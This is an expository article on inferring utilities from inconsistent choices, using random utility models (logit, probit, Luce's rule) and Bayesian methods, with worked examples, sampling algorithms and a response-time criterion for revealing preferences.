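# Bayesian revealed preference: recovering utility from noisy choices with random utility models

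## Choices, preferences and utility when people choose inconsistently

In economics and decision theory, revealed preference means working out what people want from what they choose. Its original form assumes that a person who faces the same options twice will make the same choice both times, but people often don't. Random utility models deal with this by treating each choice as the best option under a utility that varies by chance. Analysts can then use Bayesian statistics to infer, from a record of choices, a probability distribution over the utilities that could have produced it.

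*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) explains that economists want those utilities in order to predict what people will do in situations nobody has observed yet and to judge whether a policy is desirable. Both are harder when people's choices vary.

### Choosing x when y was available

The idea of revealed preference goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. If a person takes x when they could have had y, they reveal a preference for x over y. Samuelson, quoted in Isaac's lecture notes, hoped to liberate the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". It made sense to build the theory on choices because, unlike utility, they can be observed. Later economists mostly stressed that the choice-based and utility-based approaches are equivalent, which is why they now use choices to recover utility.

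Recovery only works if the choices hang together. Samuelson's test for this is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, state roughly as follows: if a person has revealed a preference for x over y, they should not reveal a preference for y over x on some other occasion. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the test to rule out longer circles as well, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. (Much of this theory concerns shopping at changing prices, where "available" means affordable.)

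Someone who passes the stronger test behaves as if they ranked the options from best to worst. A utility function is a ranking written in numbers, with u(x) greater than u(y) whenever x ranks above y. So far only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 100, 2 and 1.

Suppose someone is offered the same two options ten times and takes x eight times and y twice. The first choice of x reveals a preference for x over y, and the first choice of y reveals the opposite. This violates the weak axiom, and no ranking can put each option strictly above the other. The same would be true if the person had split five and five, or had taken x 99 times out of 100. Most people would want to conclude that eight out of ten points towards x, and to have some idea how strongly, but the deterministic theory supports neither conclusion.

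One way to explain inconsistent choices is to treat every reversal as a sign of indifference. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak considered this approach in 1959, but warned that in practice it "would probably make indifference all-pervasive" (quoted in Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025, *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*). The approach also ignores how often each option was chosen, so an eight-to-two split and a five-to-five split both count as ties.

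### How often people contradict themselves

Reversals are too common to ignore. Dohmen and Gerasimou showed 308 people in the UK and Germany 15 menus of lotteries, each with two to four options. Each person saw every menu five times, without feedback in between, and could put off choosing at a small expected cost. Only about a quarter made all 75 decisions in a way that a single ranking could explain, even with ties allowed. Consistency improved with practice, and by the end of the experiment 57.5% fitted a strict ranking, nearly twice the share at the beginning. Some of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from people still working out what they prefer, but much of it remains after practice.

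Forgetting doesn't explain this inconsistency either. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) repeated some questions far apart and others several times in a row, after telling people that the repetition in a row was coming. A large majority varied their answers in both conditions.

People are inconsistent about moral questions as well as gambles. In one experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), only 5 of 52 participants answered every repeated moral scenario the same way each time. Answers to uncontroversial scenarios were significantly more stable than answers to controversial ones, where individual stability ranged from 50% to 100%.

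That last detail fits an old regularity. People asked which of two lights is brighter make more mistakes as the lights get closer in brightness, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe the same relation in Mosteller and Nogee's 1951 work on choices between gambles. If reversals are more common when options are close, the choice frequencies that contradict the deterministic theory contain information about how far apart two options are as well as which one is better.

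### Random utility models

A menu is the set of options available in one choice. The choice probability P_A(x) is the probability that a person picks option x from menu A. For each menu, these probabilities are non-negative and add up to one. They are idealised quantities, distinct from observed frequencies. If a person picks x from A eight times out of ten, P_A(x) might be 0.8, 0.7 or some other value.

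A random utility model is a story about where choice probabilities come from. Before each choice, chance draws a utility function u from some probability distribution, and the person then picks the option with the highest utility under that draw:

P_A(x) = the probability that u(x) is the largest utility in A

The formula requires that ties have probability zero or that there is a rule for breaking them. The distribution of u must also be the same for every menu. Otherwise the model would be untestable, because one could match any pattern of choices by picking a different distribution for each menu.

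Suppose the options are coffee, tea and juice, and the draw produces one of three rankings:

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| coffee, tea, juice | 0.5 |
| tea, juice, coffee | 0.3 |
| juice, coffee, tea | 0.2 |

With all three drinks on offer, the person picks coffee with probability 0.5, because coffee comes top only in the first ranking. If juice is taken off the menu, the probability of coffee rises to 0.7, because the draws that put juice first also put coffee above tea. The table is a preference distribution, and it fixes the choice probabilities for every menu. Revealed preference with noisy choices works in the other direction, inferring the preference distribution from the choice probabilities. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak posed this problem in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959), asking which sets of choice probabilities a distribution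 over rankings could have generated.

In applied work, the analyst usually gives each option a fixed utility and adds a random term to it before the options are compared. The popular logit and probit models differ only in the distribution of this additive noise.

### One person or a crowd

Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Stochastic Choice*, give two interpretations of P_A(x). It can be the probability that one individual, observed over many trials, picks x from A, or it can be the fraction of a large population that picks x from A. In the population case, each person may have a stable ranking, but rankings differ between people. In their example of this case, we know how many customers bought Italian wine in one shop and how many bought French cheese in another, but not whether any of them were the same people.

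The two readings are easy to confuse because they share the same formula. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows how this can mislead. In an experiment on snack foods, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. These numbers don't fit a model that treats the crowd as one noisy person whose choices depend only on where the snacks sit on a single utility scale. Under that model, since KitKat beats M&M's and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, people should choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks more than 84% of the time.

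A mixed population of entirely consistent people produces the numbers with no trouble. Si gives one such mixture:

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Majority preferences can even form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups have the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but an analyst who treats the majority choice as "the preference" will find a cyclic one.

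### Where the variation comes from

Even a single person may choose x over y eight times out of ten for several reasons. Their tastes may change, so that they prefer x on most days and y on others. They may have one fixed ranking but sometimes misread or misjudge an option. Or they may be responding sensibly to something the analyst has not recorded. A commuter who takes the bus in the rain and cycles otherwise seems to choose at random if the data omit the weather. In population data, the unrecorded feature may be who is choosing.

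These explanations can produce identical choice probabilities, but they require different interpretations of the two choices of y. If those choices were errors, x was the better option all ten times, and removing y from the menu would make the person better off. If the person's tastes changed, removing y would leave them worse off on two of the ten days.

In many random utility models, a near-even split between options means that they are close in value, so choosing the worse one by mistake loses little utility. Si points out that some options are just hard to compare, such as health insurance plans with different monthly costs, provider networks and covered services. A person might choose two plans equally often even though one is far better, and the loss from a mistake could then be much larger than one would infer from the split.

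Some people may also mix their answers on purpose, as a hedge, which random utility handles badly. Someone who does this is choosing the probability of each answer, so a utility drawn afresh for each choice is at best a convenient description of their behaviour. The reversals Agranov and Ortoleva observed when they repeated a question back to back are hard to explain by changing tastes, because tastes seem unlikely to change that quickly.

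### A Bayesian analyst

Whatever the source of the variation, the analyst has a few choices and wants to infer what produced them. The first step is to estimate the probability that the person chooses x, which we assume for simplicity is either 0.8 or, if they choose at random, 0.5.

The likelihood of a candidate is the probability it gives to the choices the analyst observed. If the ten trials are independent, a person with choice probability 0.8 produces exactly eight x's with probability 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.30, where 45 is the number of ways to place two y's among ten trials. The coin-flipper does so with probability of about 0.04. The observed choices are therefore roughly seven times as probable under the first candidate.

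To turn that ratio into a probability for each candidate, the analyst needs a prior, which is the probability given to each candidate before seeing the choices. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the corresponding likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. The prior matters a good deal when there are few data. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of the 0.8 candidate is about 87%. With prior odds of nine to one in favour of the coin, the same ten choices give about 43%.

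The analyst can consider every choice probability between 0 and 1, not just two candidates. If all these values have the same prior weight and the person chooses x eight times out of ten, the posterior puts 95% of its probability between about 0.48 and 0.94, a range called a 95% credible interval. The posterior probability that the person chooses x more often than not is about 97%. Inferring utilities from the choice probability requires an assumption about the noise.

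The phrase "Bayesian revealed preference" has another meaning. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, devised a test of whether a person's choices are consistent with gathering costly information and updating beliefs by Bayes' rule. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) use the phrase for that test. In the analysis of noisy choices, by contrast, the analyst uses Bayes' rule, and the person choosing need not.

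### What more data can and cannot settle

Ten choices leave a wide interval for the probability of choosing x. If the person chooses x in 800 of 1,000 trials, the same calculation narrows the interval to roughly 0.77 to 0.82. This is ordinary sampling uncertainty, and more trials can make it as small as needed.

Another kind of uncertainty remains no matter how many people respond. Suppose a survey asks each person once to choose between A and B, and 60% choose A. As Si notes, every person might be choosing A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people might always choose A while the rest always choose B. The share of people who always choose A could therefore be anywhere from zero to 60%. Ten million more respondents would make the 60% estimate accurate to several decimal places but wouldn't narrow that range.

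Econometricians call a quantity identified if knowing all the observable choice probabilities exactly would determine it uniquely. In this survey, the overall share choosing A is identified, but the share who always choose A is not. The values of a quantity that are compatible with the same choice probabilities form its identified set. For the share who always choose A, this set runs from 0 to 60%. Asking the same people several more times would shrink the set, but it would produce a different kind of data.

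Assumptions can also narrow the range of preference distributions that fit the choices. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) notes that different distributions can produce the same choices between lotteries with money prizes if people may have any preferences except preferring a plainly worse lottery. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that the choices determine the distribution uniquely if people may only have expected utility preferences, which value a lottery by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The observations are of the same kind in both cases, so the extra precision comes entirely from the restriction to expected utility and is only as trustworthy as that restriction.

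*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) points out that most of this literature assumes people's menus are unrelated to their preferences, as if the menus had been assigned at random. This is often false, since people pick shops that stock what they like. Suppose half of a town shops where x and y are both on sale, and 80% of those shoppers buy x, while the other half shops where neither is sold. If people were assigned to shops at random, 80% would be a fair estimate of the share of the whole town that would choose x over y. But if they picked their shops by taste, we know nothing about how the other half would choose, and that share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

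Wang proves that once menus can depend on preferences in this way, a population of rational people can generate any pattern of choices, however anomalous. The data can then only bound the share of the whole population that would choose an option from a given menu, and Wang derives the tightest possible bounds. If the data cover several markets where preferences differ but the rule matching people to menus is the same, the choices identify both that rule and the shares in each market.

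## From an assumption about noise to a posterior over one person's utilities

Choice probabilities run from 0 to 1 and utilities do not, so an analyst needs a rule for getting from one to the other. An assumption about the noise supplies it. If ε(x) is the random term that joins the fixed utility u(x) in one choice, the total for option x is:

U(x) = u(x) + ε(x)

With only x and y on the menu, the person takes x when u(x) + ε(x) is larger than u(y) + ε(y). That happens when ε(y) − ε(x) is smaller than d, where d = u(x) − u(y) is the utility difference. So if F(d) stands for the probability that the noise difference ε(y) − ε(x) comes out below d,

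P_A(x) = F(d), for A = {x, y}

The analyst can also work backwards from P_A(x) to d. If P_A(x) is 0.8, then d is the point that the noise difference stays below 80% of the time. That point depends on the distribution of the noise. Most of the literature uses normal or Gumbel noise.

### Normal noise

The normal version comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens. One observer gives different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions, so Thurstone concluded that the observer's impression of each specimen must fluctuate. He gave each specimen a fixed scale value and assumed that the impressions were normally distributed around it. He left readers free to think of the fluctuating process as "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical".

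In his simplest version, Case V, the impressions of all specimens scatter independently and by the same amount, with standard deviation σ. The difference between two such impressions is also normal, with standard deviation σ√2, so

P_A(x) = Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. This is the binary probit. A choice probability of 0.8 corresponds to t = 0.84, which makes d equal to 0.84 × 1.41σ, or about 1.19σ.

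Thurstone knew that the simple version could fail. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, which makes their fluctuations correlated. His general law allows for this, but if every pair has its own correlation, each new comparison adds an unknown along with an equation, and there are always more unknowns than equations. He therefore had to assume something about the noise before he could solve for the scale values.

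### Gumbel noise and Luce's rule

Duncan Luce, another psychologist, reached the logit in 1959 without mentioning noise at all. He made an assumption about the choice probabilities themselves, now famous as independence from irrelevant alternatives: the odds of choosing x rather than y stay the same whatever else is on the menu. It follows that each option has a positive weight v(x), and that the person chooses x with a probability equal to its share of the total weight on the menu. Writing each weight as v(x) = e^u(x) gives the multinomial logit:

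P_A(x) = e^u(x) / (the sum of e^u(z) over all options z in A)

With two options this becomes P_A(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), so d is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing x. A choice probability of 0.8 means odds of four to one, so d = ln 4, or about 1.39. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) lists this two-option version, called Bradley–Terry, among the most popular models of preference.

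It took fifteen years to work out how Luce's rule relates to random utility. Train (2003) gives the history in *Logit*, a chapter of a standard textbook. Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that Luce's axioms are consistent with utility maximisation. A. Marley then found that the rule follows from noise with a Gumbel, or extreme value, distribution, which falls below t with probability exp(−e^−t). The economist Daniel McFadden (1972) showed the converse in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, which appeared in print in 1974. If the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, Luce's rule holds only if that distribution is Gumbel.

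A choice under Gumbel noise can be viewed as a race. Define T(x) = e^−U(x), which is smallest for the option with the highest utility. Under Gumbel noise, T(x) exceeds s with probability exp(−v(x)s). This is the waiting time for an alarm that is equally likely to go off at every moment, at a rate of v(x). The person chooses the option whose alarm rings first. Whenever the first alarm rings, the probability that it belongs to x is v(x) divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's rule. Adding another option to the menu adds another alarm but doesn't change the rates for x and y, so the odds of choosing x over y stay the same.

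With normal noise, adding a third option can change the odds between the first two. Suppose x beats y four times out of five, and the analyst adds an option z with the same utility as y. Under the logit, x gets 4/6 of the choices and y gets 1/6, so the odds of x over y are still four to one. Under Case V, x gets about 69% and y about 16%, which raises the odds to roughly 4.4 to one. It would take a lot of data to detect this difference.

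Similar options cause a much bigger problem. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) describes people who are evenly split between a bicycle and a pony, and are then offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour. We would expect the pony to still get half the choices and the two bicycles to share the other half. Luce's rule gives each option a third, and so does normal noise if it is independent across options. Anyone who feels like riding a pony today will rank both bicycles lower, and independent noise can't represent that shared change. The remedy is to let the noise terms of similar options rise and fall together, which normal noise allows. When McFadden wrote, computing the resulting probabilities was impractical for menus of more than four options.

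### The zero and the unit of utility

Adding 5 to every utility changes no choice, since whichever option had the highest total still has it. Doubling all the utilities and all the noise terms changes nothing either. Choice data therefore cannot determine the zero or the unit of the utility scale, even if the analyst knows every choice probability exactly. Canen and Ramsay (2023), in *Quantifying Theory in Politics*, show this for the unit in the logit model. If the noise is σ times as large as standard logit noise, the choice probabilities are the same as with standard noise and every utility coefficient divided by σ.

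Analysts settle both matters by convention. They set the utility of one option to zero, and they fix the spread of the noise. Unfortunately the conventions for the noise differ, so the same choice probability of 0.8 leads to three different numbers:

| Convention | Utility difference d |
|---|---|
| Logit, with standard Gumbel noise | 1.39 |
| Probit, with a noise difference of standard deviation 1 | 0.84 |
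| Thurstone's Case V, with each noise term of standard deviation 1 | 1.19 |

The two normal versions describe the same person in different units, like inches and centimetres. The logit differs in units too, but its noise distribution also has a slightly different shape. The noise difference in the logit has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so the utility gap of 1.39 is 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.84 for the probit.

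Under these conventions, utility is rather like temperature in Celsius. The sign of a difference and the ratio between two differences are meaningful, but calling x "twice as good" as y is not, because that ratio depends on where the zero is. If someone chooses x over y at odds of four to one and y over z at the same odds, the two differences in utility are equal under the logit, and the person should choose x over z at odds of sixteen to one, or 94% of the time.

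In the deterministic theory, only the order of the utilities mattered. The assumption about noise lets us recover their spacing too, but a wrong assumption can distort the spacing and sometimes even the order. The assumption also applies to one person at a time, because a group with mixed tastes, as in the snack-food experiment, may not fit any single utility scale.

Comparing utilities between people is harder still. Suppose Ann chooses x over y 80% of the time and Ben does 95% of the time. If we assume standard noise for both, the logit model estimates the utility difference between x and y as 1.39 for Ann and 2.94 for Ben. But Ben may prefer x to y exactly as strongly as Ann does and have less than half as much noise in his choices. These choices alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

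### Eight choices out of ten

The earlier calculation with eight choices of x in ten trials stopped at the choice probability. With the logit it can continue to the utility difference. Write p for 1 / (1 + e^−d). If the trials are independent, the likelihood of d is proportional to p⁸(1 − p)², and its logarithm is

8d − 10 ln(1 + e^d)

plus a constant. The slope of this curve is 8 − 10p, which is zero when p is 0.8. So the maximum-likelihood value, the d that makes the observed choices most probable, is ln 4, or about 1.39.

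A Bayesian analyst also needs a prior for d. Take a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, which treats x and y alike before the choices come in. It adds −d²/(2s²) to the curve, and the posterior then peaks where

8 − 10p = d/s²

The solution is about 0.90 for s = 1 and about 1.21 for s = 2. Both are below 1.39 because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero, and the narrower prior pulls it further. The peaks correspond to choice probabilities of 0.71 and 0.77.

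The curvature at the peak gives an approximate spread. For a logit with ten trials, the curvature is 10p(1 − p) + 1/s², which is 3.06 when s = 1. The standard deviation is one over the square root of the curvature, or 0.57. If the posterior were exactly normal, the 95% credible interval would run from −0.22 to 2.02, and the probability that d is positive would be 94%. With s = 2, the standard deviation is 0.70 and the probability is 96%.

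These approximations are slightly off because the true posterior has a longer right tail. For s = 1, numerical integration gives an interval from −0.17 to 2.14 and a 95% probability that d is positive. For s = 2, that probability is 97%. Albert and Chib, in *Bayesian analysis of binary and polychotomous response data* (1993), make a related criticism of maximum likelihood. Its usual statements of accuracy rest on large-sample theory and are questionable in small samples, and ten choices is a small sample.

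The 95% is the analyst's confidence that x has the higher fixed utility, while the 71% is roughly how often this person will choose x. More data could bring the 95% close to 100% without changing the 71%.

### When someone always chooses x

Suppose instead that the person picks x all ten times. The likelihood is now p¹⁰, which keeps rising as d grows, so d has no finite maximum likelihood estimate. This is a problem because people who always choose the same way are not unusual, and the method, taken literally, would assign them infinitely strong preferences.

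A proper prior, meaning one whose total probability is one, solves the problem. The likelihood never exceeds one, so its product with the prior has a finite area, and the analyst can rescale it into a posterior. The posterior peaks at about d = 1.63 for s = 1 and d = 2.65 for s = 2. A flat prior over all values of d would not help, because its product with the likelihood has infinite area.

The two peaks are now much further apart than they were after eight choices in ten. Ten unanimous choices are good evidence that d isn't small but almost no evidence about whether it is 4 or 40, so for large values the posterior mostly reproduces the prior.

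### Wide priors and neutral priors

An analyst who makes the prior on d very wide to stay neutral is assuming, before seeing any choices, that this person is probably nearly deterministic. Because d is in units of noise, a difference of 3 is enough to make choices almost certain. The choice probability is below 0.05 or above 0.95 whenever d is more than ln 19, or 2.94, from zero, and a normal prior with standard deviation 10 puts about 77% of its probability there.

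Another idea is to give every choice probability between 0 and 1 the same weight, as the earlier calculation did. Under the logit, this gives the utility difference d a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 1.81. So no prior can be flat for both the choice probability and d.

| Prior | Prior probability of a nearly deterministic person | Peak for d after 8 in 10 | Probability that d > 0 after 8 in 10 | Peak for d after 10 in 10 |
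|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, s = 1 | 0.3% | 0.90 | 95% | 1.63 |
| Normal, s = 2 | 14% | 1.21 | 97% | 2.65 |
| Normal, s = 10 | 77% | 1.38 | 98% | 5.2 |
| Flat for the choice probability | 10% | 1.10 | 97% | 2.40 |

When the person chooses x eight times in ten, all four priors lead to much the same conclusion about whether x is better. Even the widest prior gives a posterior that peaks close to the maximum-likelihood value. But if the person chooses x all ten times, the widest prior leads to a conclusion that ten trials can't support. Half of the posterior then lies above d = 8.6, where the person would pick y less than once in 5,000 choices.

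In the last row of the table, which uses a flat prior for the choice probability, the posterior for that probability peaks at 0.8. This corresponds to d = 1.39, but the same posterior plotted against d peaks at 1.10. The peak moves because changing the scale stretches some parts of the curve more than others. Medians and equal-tailed credible intervals don't have this problem, which is a reason to report them instead of peaks.

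A sensible way to choose a prior is to work out what choices it implies and check whether they are believable for the kind of person and options being studied. The analyst has to repeat this check after changing the noise distribution, because the units of utility may change with it. A prior standard deviation of 1 is nearly twice as wide relative to the noise in the usual probit as in the logit.

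When a menu has more than two options, the choice of which utility to set to zero can affect the prior and, with few data, the answer, even though that choice is supposed to be arbitrary. Suppose the analyst sets u(z) to zero and gives u(x) and u(y) independent normal priors with standard deviation 1. The difference between u(x) and u(z) then has a prior standard deviation of 1, while the difference between u(x) and u(y) has one of 1.41. Giving all three utilities the same independent prior avoids this. The choices still can't determine the utilities' common level, but the analyst can ignore it and look only at differences.

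For the probit with larger menus, *A Bayesian analysis of the multinomial probit model using marginal data augmentation* (Imai and van Dyk, 2005) places the prior directly on the quantities that the choices can identify, so the analyst can see the prior assumptions about them.

### Drawing from the posterior

For one utility difference, a computer can evaluate the posterior on a fine grid and add up the results. This is infeasible with thirty options, because the number of grid points multiplies with each additional utility. The usual alternative is to draw many random samples from the posterior and work with those.

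Albert and Chib found a neat way to do it for the probit. If the analyst could see the noisy utility differences behind the choices, estimating d would be as simple as averaging measurements. The algorithm therefore makes up values for the missing differences, estimates d from them, and uses the new d to make up better values. Statisticians call this data augmentation. *The probit model*, from an online textbook of Bayesian econometrics, sets out the general steps. For the ten choices, with the noise difference scaled to a standard deviation of 1, they are:

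1. Start with any value of d, such as 0.
2. For each of the ten choices, draw a noisy utility difference from a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation 1. Allow only positive values for the eight choices of x and only negative values for the two choices of y.
3. Add up the ten draws. Draw a new d from a normal distribution whose mean is that sum divided by 10 + 1/s², and whose variance is 1 / (10 + 1/s²).
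4. Record d, go back to step 2, and repeat several thousand times.

Each step draws one set of unknowns from its exact distribution given the other. Gibbs sampling alternates between these steps, and the distribution of the sampled values of d converges to the posterior. The textbook's example uses 10,000 iterations with a burn-in of 1,000. Analysts discard the burn-in draws because they still depend on the starting value. Consecutive draws resemble each other, so 10,000 of them contain less information than 10,000 independent draws would.

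The same method avoids the obstacle that McFadden described in 1976, the difficulty of computing choice probabilities when noise is correlated. For a larger menu, the algorithm instead draws a noisy utility for every option, subject to the chosen one being highest. This makes correlated noise practical, although the analyst also has to estimate the correlations from the choices.

The logit held out for longer, because drawing the noisy utilities doesn't make the next step simple when the noise isn't normal. Polson, Scott and Windle (2012), in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables*, solved the problem with a different sort of missing variable. Their central result allows one to write the logit likelihood for eight choices in ten as an average of simpler curves:

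p⁸(1 − p)² = 2⁻¹⁰ × the average of exp(3d − ωd²/2) over random values of ω

The 3 is the number of choices of x minus half the number of trials, and ω follows a distribution that they named Pólya-Gamma. For any fixed ω, the expression inside the average has the shape of a normal curve in d. Combining it with a normal prior is then easy, and the algorithm has two repeating steps:

1. Given the current d, draw ω from the Pólya-Gamma distribution with parameters 10 and d.
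2. Given ω, draw a new d from a normal distribution with mean 3 / (ω + 1/s²) and variance 1 / (ω + 1/s²).

One can do the arithmetic by hand by setting ω to its average value each time, which is (5/d) × tanh(d/2), or 2.5 when d is zero. Starting from d = 0 with s = 1, the mean in the second step is 3/3.5 = 0.857. Using that mean as the new d gives 0.894, and repeating the calculation gives 0.897, the posterior peak found earlier. When ω and d are drawn at random instead, the values of d keep varying around the peak, and their distribution approximates the whole posterior.

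ω is a computational device and, unlike the noisy differences in the probit, doesn't represent anything in the person's head. Polson and colleagues found their sampler the most efficient in nearly all the settings they tried, except for simple models with plenty of data, where a carefully tuned older method was slightly faster. The sampler is still used, and not only for choice data. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression and Variable Selection* (2025) applies it to sleep patterns.

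### Using the draws

Each posterior draw is a complete set of utilities that could have produced the choices, so the analyst can answer most questions by counting draws. The probability that the person ranks x above y and y above z is the share of draws in which u(x) > u(y) > u(z). For a 95% credible interval on a utility difference, the analyst sorts the draws of that difference and drops the lowest and highest 2.5%.

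Confidence in a whole ranking can be much lower than confidence in its parts. A ranking of ten options contains nine neighbouring pairs. If the analyst were 95% sure of the order within each pair, and these judgements were independent, the probability that the entire ranking is right would be about 63%. In a real posterior they usually aren't independent, since raising the utility of one option affects its comparison with both neighbours. The analyst can account for this dependence by calculating the share of posterior draws that produce the whole ranking, rather than multiplying the pairwise probabilities.

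To predict a choice, the analyst calculates its probability for each draw and averages the results. If the person has chosen x in eight of ten trials, and s = 1, the predicted probability of x on the next trial is 71%. A single best estimate of d would predict that next choice almost as well, but it does worse at predicting a series of choices. If p were exactly 0.71, the probability of choosing x in all of the next ten trials would be about 3%. Averaging over the posterior gives 7%, because some plausible values of d are large enough to make a run of ten quite likely.

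The draws also give predictions for menus the person has never faced. An analyst who has seen only choices between pairs can put three options into the multinomial logit and compute a probability for each. But those predictions rely on independence from irrelevant alternatives. If the options are a pony and two similar bicycles, more draws won't correct the error this assumption causes in the forecast for the pony.

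## Why choice frequencies alone need not reveal a preference, and what response times add

Under the logit and Thurstone's Case V, the option a person chooses more than half the time has the higher fixed utility because of how these models assume the noise is distributed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the noise is assumed only to average zero, even exact choice probabilities don't determine whether u(x) is above or below u(y). They say specialists know this well but rarely state it.

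Suppose that chance puts the total utility of x above that of y by 1 with probability 0.7, and below it by 4 with probability 0.3. The person then chooses x 70% of the time. But the mean difference is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5

so u(x) is lower than u(y) by 0.5. The noise adds 1.5 to this difference most of the time and subtracts 3.5 otherwise, which averages to zero. (The formal model rules out gaps between possible values, but one can fill the gap here with a tiny amount of probability without changing the result.) An analyst who assumes a logit would put the utility difference at ln(7/3), or +0.85, and more data would only make them more confident in the wrong sign.

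The same construction works for any choice probability strictly between 0 and 1, but it requires noise that affects the two options differently. If both noise terms are independent draws from one distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero, even if that distribution is skewed, so the option chosen more often has the higher utility.

Utility differences can be lopsided when one option offers a small chance of a large payoff. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider a choice between 1 for sure and a one-in-twenty chance of 20, made by someone whose willingness to take risks varies from one choice to the next. The person takes the gamble only 40% of the time, yet its mean utility is about 0.05 higher than that of the sure payment. When the person feels bold, the gamble seems much better than the sure payment, but when they feel cautious, it can seem worse by at most the value of that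 payment.

### Whether the mean is the preference

The argument depends on treating the mean utility difference as the person's true preference. If the noise had a median of zero instead, choice frequencies would reveal the preference, because the utility difference would be positive exactly when the person chose x more than half the time. In the example with +1 and −4, the median difference is +1, which favours x.

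Alós-Ferrer and colleagues focus on the mean because it equals u(x) − u(y), but this is true by definition in their model. A better reason is that the mean reflects total gains and losses. If the two values represent real changes in taste, then over ten typical days, always having x instead of y would gain the person 7 units on some days and lose 12 on the others. In a population, the option with the higher mean utility gives the greater total welfare. Both arguments assume that a unit of utility is worth the same on different days or to different people.

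Choices alone can't support that assumption. In the long-shot example, the sure payment has a utility of 1 in every draw. One could instead give the prize of 20 a utility of 1 in every draw, by dividing all the utilities in each draw by the utility of that prize. No choice would change, but the mean difference in utility would go from about +0.05 to about −0.05.

The median doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on which option comes out ahead in each draw. It is a natural standard if the variation comes from slips equally likely to favour either option. However, medians can form a cycle, which mean differences never do, so they may not produce a ranking. In the earlier example of three equal groups, the medians form the same cycle as the majority preferences. No fixed utilities with zero-median noise could produce those majorities, so choice data can refute the zero-median assumption.

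For predicting how often the person will choose x from this same menu, neither standard is needed. The 70% is enough.

### When the noise assumption decides the result

Assumptions about noise have changed the conclusions of empirical work too. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study of risky choice by Buschena and Zilberman (2000), in which the data favoured alternatives to expected utility when the noise was assumed to have the same variance in every choice. When the variance was allowed to differ between choices, none of the alternatives improved on expected utility for the same data.

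Suppose expected utility implies that the utility difference is the same in two pairs of gambles, but people pick the better gamble 80% of the time in one pair and 65% in the other. With constant logit noise, the estimated utility differences are 1.39 and 0.62, which contradicts the theory. If the noise is 2.2 times as large in the second pair, the contradiction disappears. A theory that lets noise vary freely is harder to refute, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

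### Adding response times

As a remedy, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose recording how long each choice takes. People generally decide faster when the options are further apart. Psychologists have found this even for questions as simple as which of two numbers is larger, and later studies found it for choices between gambles and between earlier and later rewards.

In their model, a realised utility difference of v, in either direction, leads to a response time r(|v|), where r is a decreasing function. The analyst doesn't need to know anything else about the shape of r. In the example with +1 and −4, choices of y come from large differences, so they should be fast. If r(|v|) is 4/|v| seconds, each choice of y takes one second and each choice of x takes four.

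Let p be the probability of choosing x, and let F(x)(t) and F(y)(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices that take at most t seconds. The choices reveal that u(x) is at least as high as u(y) if

F(y)(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] F(x)(t) for every t

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that, at every deadline, the person must be at least as likely to have chosen x by then as to have chosen y. If p is 0.5, the share of y choices completed by any given time cannot exceed the share of x choices completed by then. If p is 0.7, the share of y choices can be up to 7/3 times the share of x choices, so choices of y can be somewhat faster.

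The proof turns deadlines into utility differences. Write D for the realised difference. The x choices made by time t are the draws in which D is at least some cutoff v, and the y choices made by then are those in which D is at most −v. An earlier deadline means a higher cutoff. The criterion therefore says that D is at least as likely to be above v as below −v, for every positive v. The mean of any such difference can be written as

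mean of D = the integral, from v = 0 upwards, of [P(D > v) − P(D < −v)]

If the term in brackets is never negative, neither is the mean.

In the example, the bracket is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for v between 0 and 1, and −0.3 for v between 1 and 4. The total is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, as before. The negative part shows up in the response times. By two seconds, the person has made all of the y choices and none of the x choices, so the criterion fails and the analyst can't conclude that x is better.

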